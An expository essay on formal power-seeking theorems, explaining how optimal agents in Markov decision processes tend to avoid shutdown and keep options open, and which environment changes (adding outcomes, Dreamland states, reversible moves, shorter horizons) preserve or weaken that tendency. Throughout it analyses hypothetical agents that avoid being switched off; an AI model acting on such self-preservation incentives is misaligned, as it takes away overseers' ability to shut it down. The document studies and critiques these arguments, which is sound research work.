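# Which changes to an environment preserve power-seeking incentives in formal models

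## What do the power-seeking theorems claim, and what could a change of situation preserve?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about idealised decision-makers. Each shows that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of the goals a decision-maker could have. The best-known ones appear in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper gave a formal basis to an older argument that an AI with almost any task would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, whether or not its builders wanted that. Stephen Omohundro wrote about the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the wording that most later authors quote.

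Bostrom (2012) presented the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental value is something worth having because it helps one get something else, such as money. According to the thesis, several such values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

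The thesis covers a range of goals and a range of situations, but the goals have had most of the attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critical study, quotes three later statements of the thesis in a footnote, and two of them don't mention situations. The subject here is the range of situations, and in particular whether a tendency to avoid shutdown in one environment persists when someone alters that environment.

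Bostrom did not think that agents would seek intelligence, resources and self-preservation in every situation. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may find nothing left to acquire if its rivals have already taken all the reachable resources, or may find gathering resources not worth the effort if it lacks efficient technology for doing so. Software that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve a particular copy. These exceptions are sensible, but Bostrom lists them without giving a rule for predicting which changes matter.

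### States, actions and rewards

Stating a rule of that kind requires a description of situations precise enough to change one piece at a time. Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards. An MDP has a finite list of *states*, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, which Turner uses as an example in a plain-language companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a state is the game screen. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and a *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

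A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and represents what the agent wants. The *discount rate*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later reward counts. At γ = 1/2, reward one turn away is worth half as much as reward now, and reward two turns away is worth a quarter. The closer γ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent. An *optimal policy* yields the largest total discounted reward possible in the environment. As γ approaches 1, rewards along the way matter less relative to the long-run reward per step. Policies that maximise this long-run reward per step, which depends only on where the agent ends up, are *average-optimal*.

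A *terminal state* is one that the agent cannot leave, because every action leads back to it. The agent collects that state's reward again at each later step. The models usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, so the off state has a reward like any other state. The mathematics doesn't require that reward to be low, so an agent can prefer to be off.

Turner and colleagues hold the states and transitions fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

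### An off switch and a hub

In the smallest useful case, the agent has two actions in the start state. One leads to shutdown, a single terminal state. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can reach any one of k terminal outcomes. The companion post describes the k = 2 case as a game in which the agent can either eat candy now and stay with candy forever, or wait one turn and then choose between chocolate and a hug.

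Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, for instance any number from 0 to 1 with equal chance, and that the agent is very far-sighted. The agent then does best to end up in the terminal state with the highest reward, so it switches off only if the off state has a higher reward than all k outcomes. Ties have probability zero because the distribution is continuous, and each of the k + 1 terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward because all the rewards are drawn in the same way. Switching off is therefore optimal with probability 1/(k+1), and going on to the hub is optimal with probability k/(k+1), whatever the shape of the distribution. With k = 3, these probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4.

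The companion post applies the same arithmetic to a position in noughts and crosses. Five moves end the game at once, and one move continues it and can lead to five more endings. Each of the ten endings is best for 10% of goals, so each game-ending move is optimal for 10% and the move that continues the game is optimal for 50%.

How often switching off is optimal depends on how far-sighted the agent is. To continue, the agent must spend a turn at the hub, which has its own reward, before reaching an outcome. If we ignore the start state, which both routes share, and rescale, the agent compares the reward of the off state with (1 − γ) times the reward of the hub plus γ times the reward of the best outcome. When γ is close to 0, only the hub and the off state matter, and each has the higher reward half the time. With three outcomes and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that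 switching off is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4. This is 0.275 at γ = 0.9 and falls to 1/4 only as γ approaches 1.

The hub also has more POWER than the off state. Turner and colleagues use capitals to distinguish this quantity from the everyday word. A state's POWER is the average, over reward functions, of the best (suitably normalised) value an agent can obtain from that state, excluding the reward of the state itself. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a hub with three outcomes has POWER 3/4, the expected highest of three draws. The off state, where the agent has no choice, has POWER 1/2. But an action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The share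 of reward functions for which an action is optimal is therefore a more direct guide to shutdown avoidance than POWER.

The paper's general result on shutdown covers far larger environments than the hub. If an agent could stay forever in any of several reachable states, including the off state, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. "Tend" is defined technically by swapping rewards between states, and it does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. In Pac-Man with its score removed, for example, most reward functions over the game's states make it average-optimal not to walk into a ghost, although few of those functions resemble the usual score. The paper notes that its theorems give only sufficient conditions, concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and do not prove that a hypothetical superintelligent system would seek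 power.

### What might survive a change

If an engineer cuts the number of outcomes reachable through the hub from three to two, whether the tendency to avoid shutdown survives depends on which of three things "tendency" means.

A change of situation may preserve the structural condition that a theorem needs. This condition concerns only states and transitions, so one can check it without knowing anything about goals. The shutdown result strictly favours survival only if the agent can reach at least two terminal states besides the off state. The condition therefore still holds if a change removes some outcomes but leaves at least two of these states reachable.

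The incentive may mean the share of reward functions that favour going on. The cut lowers this share from 3/4 to 2/3. So the condition can hold before and after a change even though the share changes, and a theorem that guarantees "more than half" in both cases would not show the difference.

It may instead mean the choice of one agent with one reward function. An agent that values the off state at 3, and the hub and every outcome at 1, switches off whatever the value of k.

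| Outcomes behind the hub (k) | Strict structural condition | Share of reward functions favouring survival | Agent with off state at 3, all else at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | 1/2 | switches off |
| 2 | holds | 2/3 | switches off |
| 3 | holds | 3/4 | switches off |
| 9 | holds | 9/10 | switches off |
| 99 | holds | 99/100 | switches off |

A change can also make an individual agent switch from survival to shutdown even as the share of reward functions favouring survival rises. Consider an agent that values the off state at 2, one particular outcome at 3, and all other states at 1. If it is far-sighted, it goes on to the hub while that outcome is available. If that outcome is replaced with ten others, each worth 1 to this agent, the number of outcomes rises from 3 to 12 and the share favouring survival rises from 3/4 to 12/13. The agent now switches off, because it avoided shutdown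 only to reach the outcome that was removed.

A reward function covers a fixed list of states, so it assigns no value to a state added later. "The same agent in a larger environment" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify what the new states are worth to the agent. In these examples, the new outcomes are assumed to be worth 1. For a real system, we would have to find out their value.

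Thorstad bases his main objection to the theorems on an agent of this sort. In an example environment from Turner and colleagues' paper, he assigns the off state a value of 3 and no other state more than 2. The agent shuts itself down, although it would survive under most shufflings of the same values among the states. He calls facts about the shuffled versions "motivationally inert", since the agent maximises the values it has. He grants that the theorems might still bear on how easily the agent could have turned out otherwise, but doubts that counting shufflings settles this. A man who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Each crime we add to the list increases the number of shufflings of his values that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to have been a criminal.

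That seems right about the individual, but the share still has a narrower use. If we know only that an agent's reward function came from a random process like the one in the hub example, the probability that it will go on is k/(k+1). We usually know more about a trained system, because training has already produced whatever goals or dispositions it has, and people have watched it behave. Suppose an observer sees a far-sighted agent go on to the hub when there are three outcomes, and an engineer then removes one of them, picked in advance. The share for two outcomes is 2/3, but the probability that this agent still goes on is 2/3 divided by 3/4, or 8/9, because the observation has ruled out agents that prefer the off state to all three outcomes. If the engineer had instead added outcomes and left the old three in place, this agent would certainly go on, even though the share would still be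 below 1.

So the claim that a particular trained system has a convergent drive, and will keep it in a new setting, is about one agent's choice. A theorem about the share can support that claim only with further premises about where the system's goals came from and how they extend to the new states. Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's wording, where Bostrom moves from saying that certain means would serve many goals to saying that many agents will pursue those means. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Turner also has reservations about the step to trained systems. In a 2023 note at the top of the companion post, he stands by the post's narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic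 picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that an agent carries from one situation to another and may or may not resist. He points out that people regularly file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They have a reason to file, which lasts as long as the circumstances that supply it. His paper closes with a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In some situations, promoting human welfare may be the best way for it to get more decimals. If destroying humanity would yield more decimals, the machine would change its behavior at once without any change in its goal.

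## How does a symmetry of the environment produce a tendency to keep options open?

The calculation for the hub assumed that rewards were drawn independently from a single distribution. Turner and colleagues prove a result without this assumption. Their main premise, which concerns only the environment, is that one part of it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do in another part.

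### Two rooms and an off switch

The main illustration has eight states. From the start, the agent can switch off, which is terminal, or enter one of two rooms. The left-hand room's entrance, L0, leads to two inner states, L1 and L2. The right-hand room's entrance, R0, leads to R1 and R2. Inside a room, the agent can move back and forth between the inner states, but it cannot return to the start. The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 as long as it likes, but from L2 it must go back to L1.

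The right-hand room seems to offer more options. Turner and colleagues make "options" precise using *visit distributions*. A visit distribution lists how much an agent visits each state when it follows a given policy from a given starting state. Being in a state now counts 1, being there one step later counts γ, two steps later γ², and so on. Adding up these amounts for each state gives one list per policy (of expected totals, if transitions are random). The set of lists available from a state represents the agent's options there.

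At γ = 1/2, an agent in L1 has two options. If it stays, the list has 2 for L1 and 0 for every other state. If it alternates between L1 and L2, the list has 4/3 for L1 and 2/3 for L2. An agent in R1 has two matching options and can also move to R2 and stay there, which gives 1 for R1 and 1 for R2. An agent in the off state has one option. The counts in every list add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, so options differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

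An option's value under a given reward function is the sum, over all states, of the state's count times its reward. The optimal value at a state is the highest value among the options there. Some options never affect this optimal value. In the right-hand room, for example, alternating is never the only best plan, because the agent does at least as well by settling in whichever inner state has the higher reward. An option is *non-dominated* if it is strictly better than all the others for at least one reward function and discount rate. Alternating is non-dominated in the left-hand room, because the agent can't settle in L2.

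### POWER in the two rooms

POWER turns the options at a state into a single number:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value at state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for starting in s and cannot influence it. The factor in front turns the total, which would otherwise usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into a kind of average reward per step.

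Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The off state then has POWER 1/2, as in the hub example. R1 has POWER 2/3 because the agent can settle in the better of R1 and R2, and the expected value of the higher of two draws is 2/3.

If L2 has the higher reward, an agent starting at L1 alternates between the two states, collecting L2's reward first. Its discounted average reward is (L2's reward + γ × L1's reward)/(1 + γ). If L1 has the higher reward, the agent stays, and L1's reward replaces L2's in that expression. In both cases, the first term of the numerator is the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and the second is γ times L1's reward, which averages γ/2. The POWER of L1 is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

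| State | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When γ is close to 0, L1 has almost as much POWER as R1, since only the next step counts and both states offer a choice of two next states. The gap widens as γ rises, because a far-sighted agent loses more from being unable to stay in L2.

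Differences of this kind persist for far-sighted agents only where a move is hard to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, L1 and L2 therefore differ in POWER by at most 0.01. The agent cannot undo switching off or entering a room, and the gaps in POWER between the off state, L1 and R1 remain as γ approaches 1.

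The values in the table depend on uniformly distributed rewards. If the agent is certain to get a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the highest possible POWER and R1 has none. Any general claim that R1 has more POWER than the off state must account for reward functions like this one.

### Copies, orbits and "most"

Turner and colleagues deal with the problem by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose L1 swaps with R1, and L2 swaps with R2. The two options at L1, staying and alternating, then become staying and alternating at R1, which has three options in total. In the paper's terms, the options at R1 *contain a copy* of the options at L1. The definition allows only relabellings that swap states in pairs or leave them in place, so applying the same relabelling twice restores the original.

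The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If all eight states have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight members. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is likewise the set of its rearranged versions.

A claim such as "R1 has at least as much POWER as L1" holds for *most* distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give R1 strictly more POWER as give L1 strictly more. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one vote. They acknowledge in a footnote that the members need not be equally probable.

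This is a weaker requirement than the word "most" suggests, because a side that ties every vote still meets it. One example is the orbit in which one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, for an agent at the start with γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going right is best if the reward is in R0, R1 or R2, and going left is best if it is in L0, L1 or L2, so the vote is tied at three each. In the other two cases, either switching off is best or all the options are equally good.

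In other orbits, one action is optimal more often than any other. For example, if one state has a reward of 10, another has 6 and the remaining six have 0, there are 56 possible arrangements. At γ = 0.9, going right is optimal for 25 of them, going left for 20 and switching off for 11.

### Why the larger branch cannot lose the vote

Going right can tie with going left in such a vote but cannot lose. To see why, take any reward function that makes going left better than going right, and swap the rewards of the two entrances, and those of the matching inner states, as before.

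After the exchange, the agent can earn at least as much on the right as it could earn on the left before. The best plan on the left has a counterpart on the right, and that counterpart now passes through the same rewards at the same times. The exchange also limits what the agent can earn on the left. Every plan there now earns what its counterpart on the right earned before, which was at most the old best on the right. This gives a chain of comparisons:

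right after ≥ left before > right before ≥ left after

If going left is better under a reward function, going right is better after the exchange. Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each left-favouring member of an orbit therefore has its own right-favouring partner, and the left-favouring members cannot be in the majority.

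The argument still holds when the agent can switch off, because the exchange does not change the reward of the off state. If going left was at least as good as switching off before the exchange, going right is at least as good as switching off after it.

The same exchange does not always turn a reward function that favours going right into one that favours going left. Suppose that R2 has a reward of 10, L1 has 6 and everything else has 0. At γ = 0.9 the agent goes right and settles in R2. After the exchange, L2 has the 10 and R1 has the 6. The agent still does better on the right, where it can collect 6 at every step, because it can collect the 10 on the left only at every second step. In the orbit of 56 arrangements, five right-favouring members have no left-favouring partner, which accounts for the margin of 25 to 20.

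The proof for POWER has the same form, but it uses distributions over reward functions instead of single reward functions, and the average best value instead of the best value.

### The conditions on states and actions

Proposition 6.6 in the paper shows that if the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the state with the copy has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. If that state also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, as R1 does with the plan of settling in R2, the reverse claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In at least one orbit, then, more distributions give greater POWER to the state with the copy than to the other state.

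The proposition also explains the order of the values in the table. Shuffling rewards drawn independently from a single distribution leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A guarantee of at least as much POWER for most members of the orbit therefore applies to that distribution itself.

Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. It assumes that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and it draws two conclusions under different reachability conditions:

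- **POWER.** If the agent cannot return to its present state after the action with fewer options, the action with more options leads on average to at least as much POWER, for most distributions.
- **Optimality.** Suppose the agent can enter the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now. Then the action with more options is optimal with at least as high a probability as the other, for most distributions.

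If the larger set of options includes a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse claims fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 there may be no advantage, because an agent in the two-room environment then compares only the rewards of the off state, L0 and R0.

The step of the proof that involved switching off relies on the optimality condition. Suppose a third action led from the start to R2 by another route. Exchanging the rewards would then change that action's value too. After the exchange, going right might be better than going left but worse than the third action, so left-favouring reward functions might no longer pair with right-favouring ones.

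Both conditions hold in the two-room environment. Turner and colleagues suggest a more familiar application, in which a robot crosses a room containing a vase. Immediately breaking the vase removes options and adds none, so optimal policies would tend to avoid doing so.

### Far-sighted agents

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 apply at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues call the symmetries they need "hard-to-satisfy". The copy has to match step for step. If an engineer adds a state to the corridor into the right-hand room, the agent reaches R1 and R2 one step later than it would reach L1 and L2. No relabelling then makes the counts on the two sides agree, so Proposition 6.9 no longer applies to the choice between left and right, even though the right-hand room itself has not changed.

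Such delays do not matter to an agent that maximises its long-run reward per step. The only feature of a plan that affects this reward is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which the paper calls a *recurrent state distribution*. Six of these are available from the start of the two-room environment. The agent can spend all its time in the off state, L1, R1 or R2, or divide its time equally between the two inner states of either room.

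Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run distributions. Average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set if it contains a copy of the smaller one, and if any distribution outside both sets that could be strictly best shares no states with those inside them. In the two-room environment, the distributions on the right contain a copy of those on the left, and the only other distribution is the off state, which belongs to neither room. The longer corridor makes no difference. The theorem applies to many environments because environments are often built from similar parts. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, relabelling the rooms turns the long-run distributions in one into those in another.

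Corollary 6.14 requires even less symmetry. It is the previous section's result that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any one particular state, such as shutdown, and it needs only states in which the agent can remain. A long-run distribution consisting of one such state is easy to copy, because any single state can be swapped with any other. The rest of the environment can be completely irregular. Two reachable states of this kind are enough, and with a third the reverse claim fails. The condition on leftover distributions holds automatically, because the comparison is between one state and everything else.

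These last two results are about where an agent ends up, which does not always determine what it does on the way. A robot that tends not to idle forever at the centre of a room may still pass through the centre. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must have avoided it. Similarly, at a fork where two irreversible actions lead to separate sets of destinations, a tendency to end up in one set implies a tendency to take the action that leads to it.

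The results are also exact only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for all γ close enough to 1. They leave to future work the corresponding link between average-optimal choices and choices that are optimal when γ is close to 1.

### How large is the majority?

The definition of "most" covers both a tie and a majority of 99 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that an environment with more symmetries can guarantee a larger majority. Their proof also covers many decision procedures that are not optimal.

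A set B contains *n copies* of a set A if there are n relabellings that each map A onto a part of B and leave the other copies in place. Each reward function that favours A then has n partners that favour B, and no two reward functions that favour A share a partner. So in every orbit, at least n members favour B for each one that favours A. If ties count for B, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B.

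In a version of Pac-Man with three endings, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. These endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the ghost the 10. Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's turns these into the two orders that give the apple the 10, and swapping it with the cherry's turns them into the two that give the cherry the 10. Eating a fruit is therefore best in exactly twice as many orders as dying to the ghost.

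In the two-room environment, the agent can stay in three states besides the off state (L1, R1 and R2). So n is 3, and avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. The 2021 result guaranteed only half. In the orbit of 56 arrangements above, avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for 45, or about 80%, and switching off is the only average-optimal choice for the other 11.

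For a hub with k outcomes, the guaranteed share is k/(k + 1), the same as for independent rewards in the previous section. The new result holds within each orbit, so it doesn't require rewards to be independent. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but they do not calculate this figure.

The guarantee rises in whole-number steps, so adding a single outcome to an environment may not change it. Suppose the agent could stay in any of five states, and we compare two of them with the other three. The three contain only one full copy of the two, so the proven minimum is 1 to 1, although Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the true minimum is 3 to 2.

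In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes this work as showing that more parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. However, the proof establishes only a minimum share of settings, which rises with the number of copies. The actual share can be well above the minimum, as in the orbit of 56. So the theorem does not rule out a change to the environment that raises the minimum but lowers the actual share.

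### Where the rankings stop

All these results compare two things at a time. The off state has less POWER than L1 for most distributions, and L1 has less than R1 for most distributions. But Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities may consist of different distributions, so their theorem does not show that most distributions rank all three states in that order. Two majorities of 60% can have as little as 20% of the members in common. An action can also win a pairwise comparison without being optimal for more than half of the orbit. Going right beat going left by 25 to 20 in the orbit of 56, but 25 is less than half of the orbit.

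POWER also counts options that an agent would almost certainly miss. Turner and colleagues imagine an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. Behind one door, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. Behind a second door, two particular actions each lead to a different outcome, and all the rest lead to a third. For most distributions, the second door leads to more POWER because it offers three outcomes rather than two. An agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly discover both outcomes behind the first door but only one behind the second. For such agents, Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do.

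One limit, mentioned in the previous section, is that an action can lead to more POWER than another and still be optimal for fewer reward functions (Proposition B.1).

A simple arrangement with the same numbers as the paper's counterexample shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent can stay in any of three places, A, B and C. It can move from the start to A or B, from A to B, and from B to C, but it can never go back. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, A has POWER 3/4 because the agent can still choose among all three places. B has POWER 2/3 because only B and C remain.

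But the agent should go to A first only if A has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. If B or C is best, passing through A means spending one step at a lower reward instead of at the best one.

POWER and the probability of being optimal differ here because POWER takes into account the size of gains and losses, not just how many reward functions favor each choice. For two thirds of reward functions, going straight to B is better, but only by a single step's difference in reward. For the remaining third, going to B permanently prevents the agent from reaching the best place. When POWER is averaged over all reward functions, these large losses outweigh the more frequent small gains.

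The problem extends beyond uniform rewards. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions, yet Turner and colleagues show that the first action does not tend to be optimal (Proposition B.4). So an engineer who adds an outcome to an environment can give a state more POWER without making it worth visiting for most reward functions. Whether the state is worth visiting also depends on whether the agent can reach the other outcomes sooner by another route.

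## Which changes to the environment keep the tendency, and which weaken or reverse it?

The hub example is small enough to show exactly what each change does. It starts with a far-sighted agent and a hub with three outcomes, where going on is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions if rewards are independent. The published theorems concern structural conditions and orbits, while the exact shares for altered hubs and the results about a single agent's behavior are short calculations from the definitions.

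### Relabelling the states

Renaming the states without changing the pattern of transitions preserves the tendency. If one set of options contained a copy of another before the change, it still does, because the same swap of states works under the new names. An orbit already includes every arrangement of the rewards, so renaming the states only reorders its members, and the same number of them favor each set of options as before.

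A single agent also behaves as before if each reward moves with its state. Otherwise, its choice can change. For example, a robot that earns reward only next to a beacon stays on while the beacon is in a reachable room, but shuts itself down if someone moves the beacon into the shutdown bay. Moving the beacon gives the robot a different reward function from the same orbit, but doesn't change the map of possible moves or the share of reward functions that favour staying on.

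### Adding and removing outcomes behind "stay on"

Increasing the number of outcomes behind the hub from three to nine lowers the probability that switching off is optimal from 1/4 to 1/10. The majority that Turner and Tadepalli guarantee in every orbit rises from 3/4 to 9/10.

Adding an outcome never makes going on less attractive to an individual agent. It does not change the rewards of the off state or the hub, and the agent can ignore the new outcome unless it is better than the old ones. An agent that strictly preferred to go on therefore still does, while one that preferred to switch off may now go on. For example, if an agent values the off state at 2 and each of the three old outcomes at 1, adding one outcome worth 3 changes its choice. Under independent rewards, increasing the number of outcomes from three to nine changes the choice of 60% of the agents that would have switched off,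 and of no others.

The same argument works in any environment and at any discount rate, as long as the old states keep their rewards, the old routes stay open, and the agent can reach the new options only by staying on. The agent must also be optimal, which includes knowing that the new options exist.

Removing outcomes has the opposite effect from adding them. It can change an agent's choice from staying on to switching off, but not the reverse. Replacing an outcome removes one and adds another, so it can change the agent's choice in either direction.

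An agent can also lose options by moving through an unchanged environment, and this can remove its reason to avoid shutdown. For example, if the earlier agent that avoids shutdown only to reach one particular outcome ends up behind a door that cuts it off from that outcome, switching off becomes its best move. Turner's post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* takes a case in which survival is strictly optimal for 99.99% of the variants of a reward function. It concludes that those variants favour avoiding death in every situation the agent might find itself in, because the death states are strictly worse for them. That conclusion holds only while the agent can still reach something it prefers to being off.

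### Adding states behind shutdown

Thorstad uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion in what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the off state in the two-room environment with a large network of states. The agent can stay in its current state or move to any other state in the network in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

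If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem which showed that the right-hand room is favoured over the left-hand one then shows that Dreamland is favoured over both, at every discount rate. Three states are enough for this, one to match a room's entrance and two to match its inner states.

In the hub example, a far-sighted agent enters a Dreamland of m states if one of them has the highest reward. With k outcomes behind the hub, the probability of this is m/(m + k). For k = 3, it is 1/4 when Dreamland has one state, 1/2 when it has three, and 4/5 when it has twelve. The last figure doesn't require independent rewards. Twelve states contain four separate copies of the three outcomes, so entering Dreamland is average-optimal for at least 4/5 of every orbit. The result depends on the ratio of Dreamland states to outcomes behind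 the hub. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* makes the same point about death, where one way to die and n ways to live give the same result as two ways to die and 2n ways to live.

Thorstad argues against using the theorems as evidence of a serious danger. He says such a danger must be durable, meaning hard to fix, and he poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks the theorems reveal one.

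They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad argues that there would then be a simple fix, because most artificial agents that were taught about Dreamland would go there and count sheep.

This fix conflicts with the reason people build agents, which is to do things outside Dreamland. An agent that went to sleep at the first opportunity would be useless, and its builders would presumably retrain it until it stayed out. The agents left in use would be those that value some outside outcome more than anything in Dreamland, and Dreamland would not restrain them. For example, an agent that values its best outside outcome at 3 and every dream state at 0 will stay out however many dream states there are. An agent that stays out is also more likely to avoid an ordinary off switch. Suppose the rewards are independent and an agent has chosen one of three outside outcomes over a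 Dreamland of twelve states. If someone then adds a separate off state, the agent will avoid it with probability 15/16, compared with 3/4 for an agent we know nothing about.

Dreamland must also run on some machine. If the agent can reach an off state only from inside Dreamland, then an agent that has entered a twelve-state Dreamland can end up in any of thirteen states, and it chooses the off state with probability 1/13. Dreamland would then have moved the incentive to avoid shutdown without removing it.

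The other reply to the dilemma is that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the dream states are and value them all about equally. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that produced the original result. If replacing the off state with a large network makes no difference to what agents do, then we can infer little about how often they will choose shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. He adds that the discussion must then turn to how agents evaluate states, where most of the theorems no longer help.

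The counting argument can still work if it counts only differences that matter to the agent. When all the dream states must have the same reward, Dreamland is in effect one option, and entering it is optimal for 1/4 of reward functions, just like switching off. But the argument for shutdown avoidance then needs a further premise, that the three outside outcomes differ in value to the agent in a way the dream states do not. This is plausible for many tasks, since people train systems to value a patient's recovery or a win in a game, but hardly ever to value one dream state over another. However, the premise is about the agent's goals, and Thorstad is right that the theorem does not establish it.

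The Dreamland result depends heavily on this premise. Suppose an observer assigns probability p to the agent valuing all twelve dream states equally, and otherwise treats their rewards as independent. The probability that the agent enters is then 4/5 − 11p/20, which is below one half when p exceeds 6/11.

### Making moves reversible

In the original hub example with uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in POWER between the hub and the off state is 1/4 at every discount rate. Suppose an engineer now lets the agent move between the two states in one step, in either direction. Turner and colleagues prove that the gap for such pairs of states is at most (c − b)(1 − γ) when rewards lie between b and c (Proposition 5.5). The new gap is therefore at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

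For γ close to 1, the share of reward functions that favour going straight to the hub rises from 3/4 to 4/5. The agent can now return to the hub any number of times, so switching off first is best only if the off state has a higher reward than the hub and all three outcomes.

An agent loses less by switching off when it can return afterwards. Consider an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 1 per step in one outcome and nothing elsewhere. When shutdown is permanent, being at the hub is worth 99 to this agent and being off is worth 0. When the agent can go back to the hub after one step, being off is worth 98.01, a loss of only 0.99. A single reward of 1 would then be enough to make it switch off for a step, whereas it would need 99 if shutdown were permanent. An agent that maximises only its long-run average reward would lose nothing by switching off for a step. The result on shutdown does not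 rule this out, because the off state is no longer terminal.

The bound applies only if the agent can return in one step, with certainty, whenever it wants. If a restart took 100 steps, the same agent would lose about 63. The bound does not apply if the operators decide whether to restart the agent.

### Shortening the horizon or lengthening the route

At γ = 0, switching off is optimal half the time, however many outcomes lie beyond the hub. For uniform rewards, the earlier formula for three outcomes extends to k outcomes. The probability that switching off is optimal is

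1/2 − γ(k − 1)/(2(k + 1))

Extra outcomes therefore have less effect on a short-sighted agent. At γ = 1/2, going from three outcomes to nine lowers the probability from 0.375 to 0.3. For a far-sighted agent, the same change lowers it from 0.25 to 0.1.

A longer route to the outcomes makes no difference to average-optimal policies, but it affects agents that discount the future in a similar way to a shorter horizon. At γ = 0.9, switching off is optimal with probability 0.41 if the agent must pass through ten states in a row before it reaches the three outcomes, compared with 0.275 if it only has to cross the hub.

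A longer horizon can make an agent go on or switch off, depending on what it values. Suppose an agent values the hub at 1, the off state at 2 and the best outcome after the hub at 3. It goes on if its discount factor γ is above 1/2 and switches off if γ is below 1/2. If it instead values the hub at 3 and the best outcome after it at 1, it goes on only when γ is below 1/2, because the reward it wants is the one at the hub.

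### Adding randomness

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition in their main theorem hard to satisfy. But the condition is only sufficient, so when it fails, the theorem doesn't establish whether the tendency remains.

Suppose every attempt to move from the hub to an outcome can fail, with a different probability for each outcome, and that failure switches the agent off. The off state is then the only state in which the agent can be certain to end up. Corollary 6.14 requires at least one other such state, so it does not apply. But every far-sighted agent still makes the same choice between the hub and the off state as before, because a gamble between an outcome and being off is better than being off for certain whenever the outcome is better than being off. The share that favours going on is therefore still exactly 3/4.

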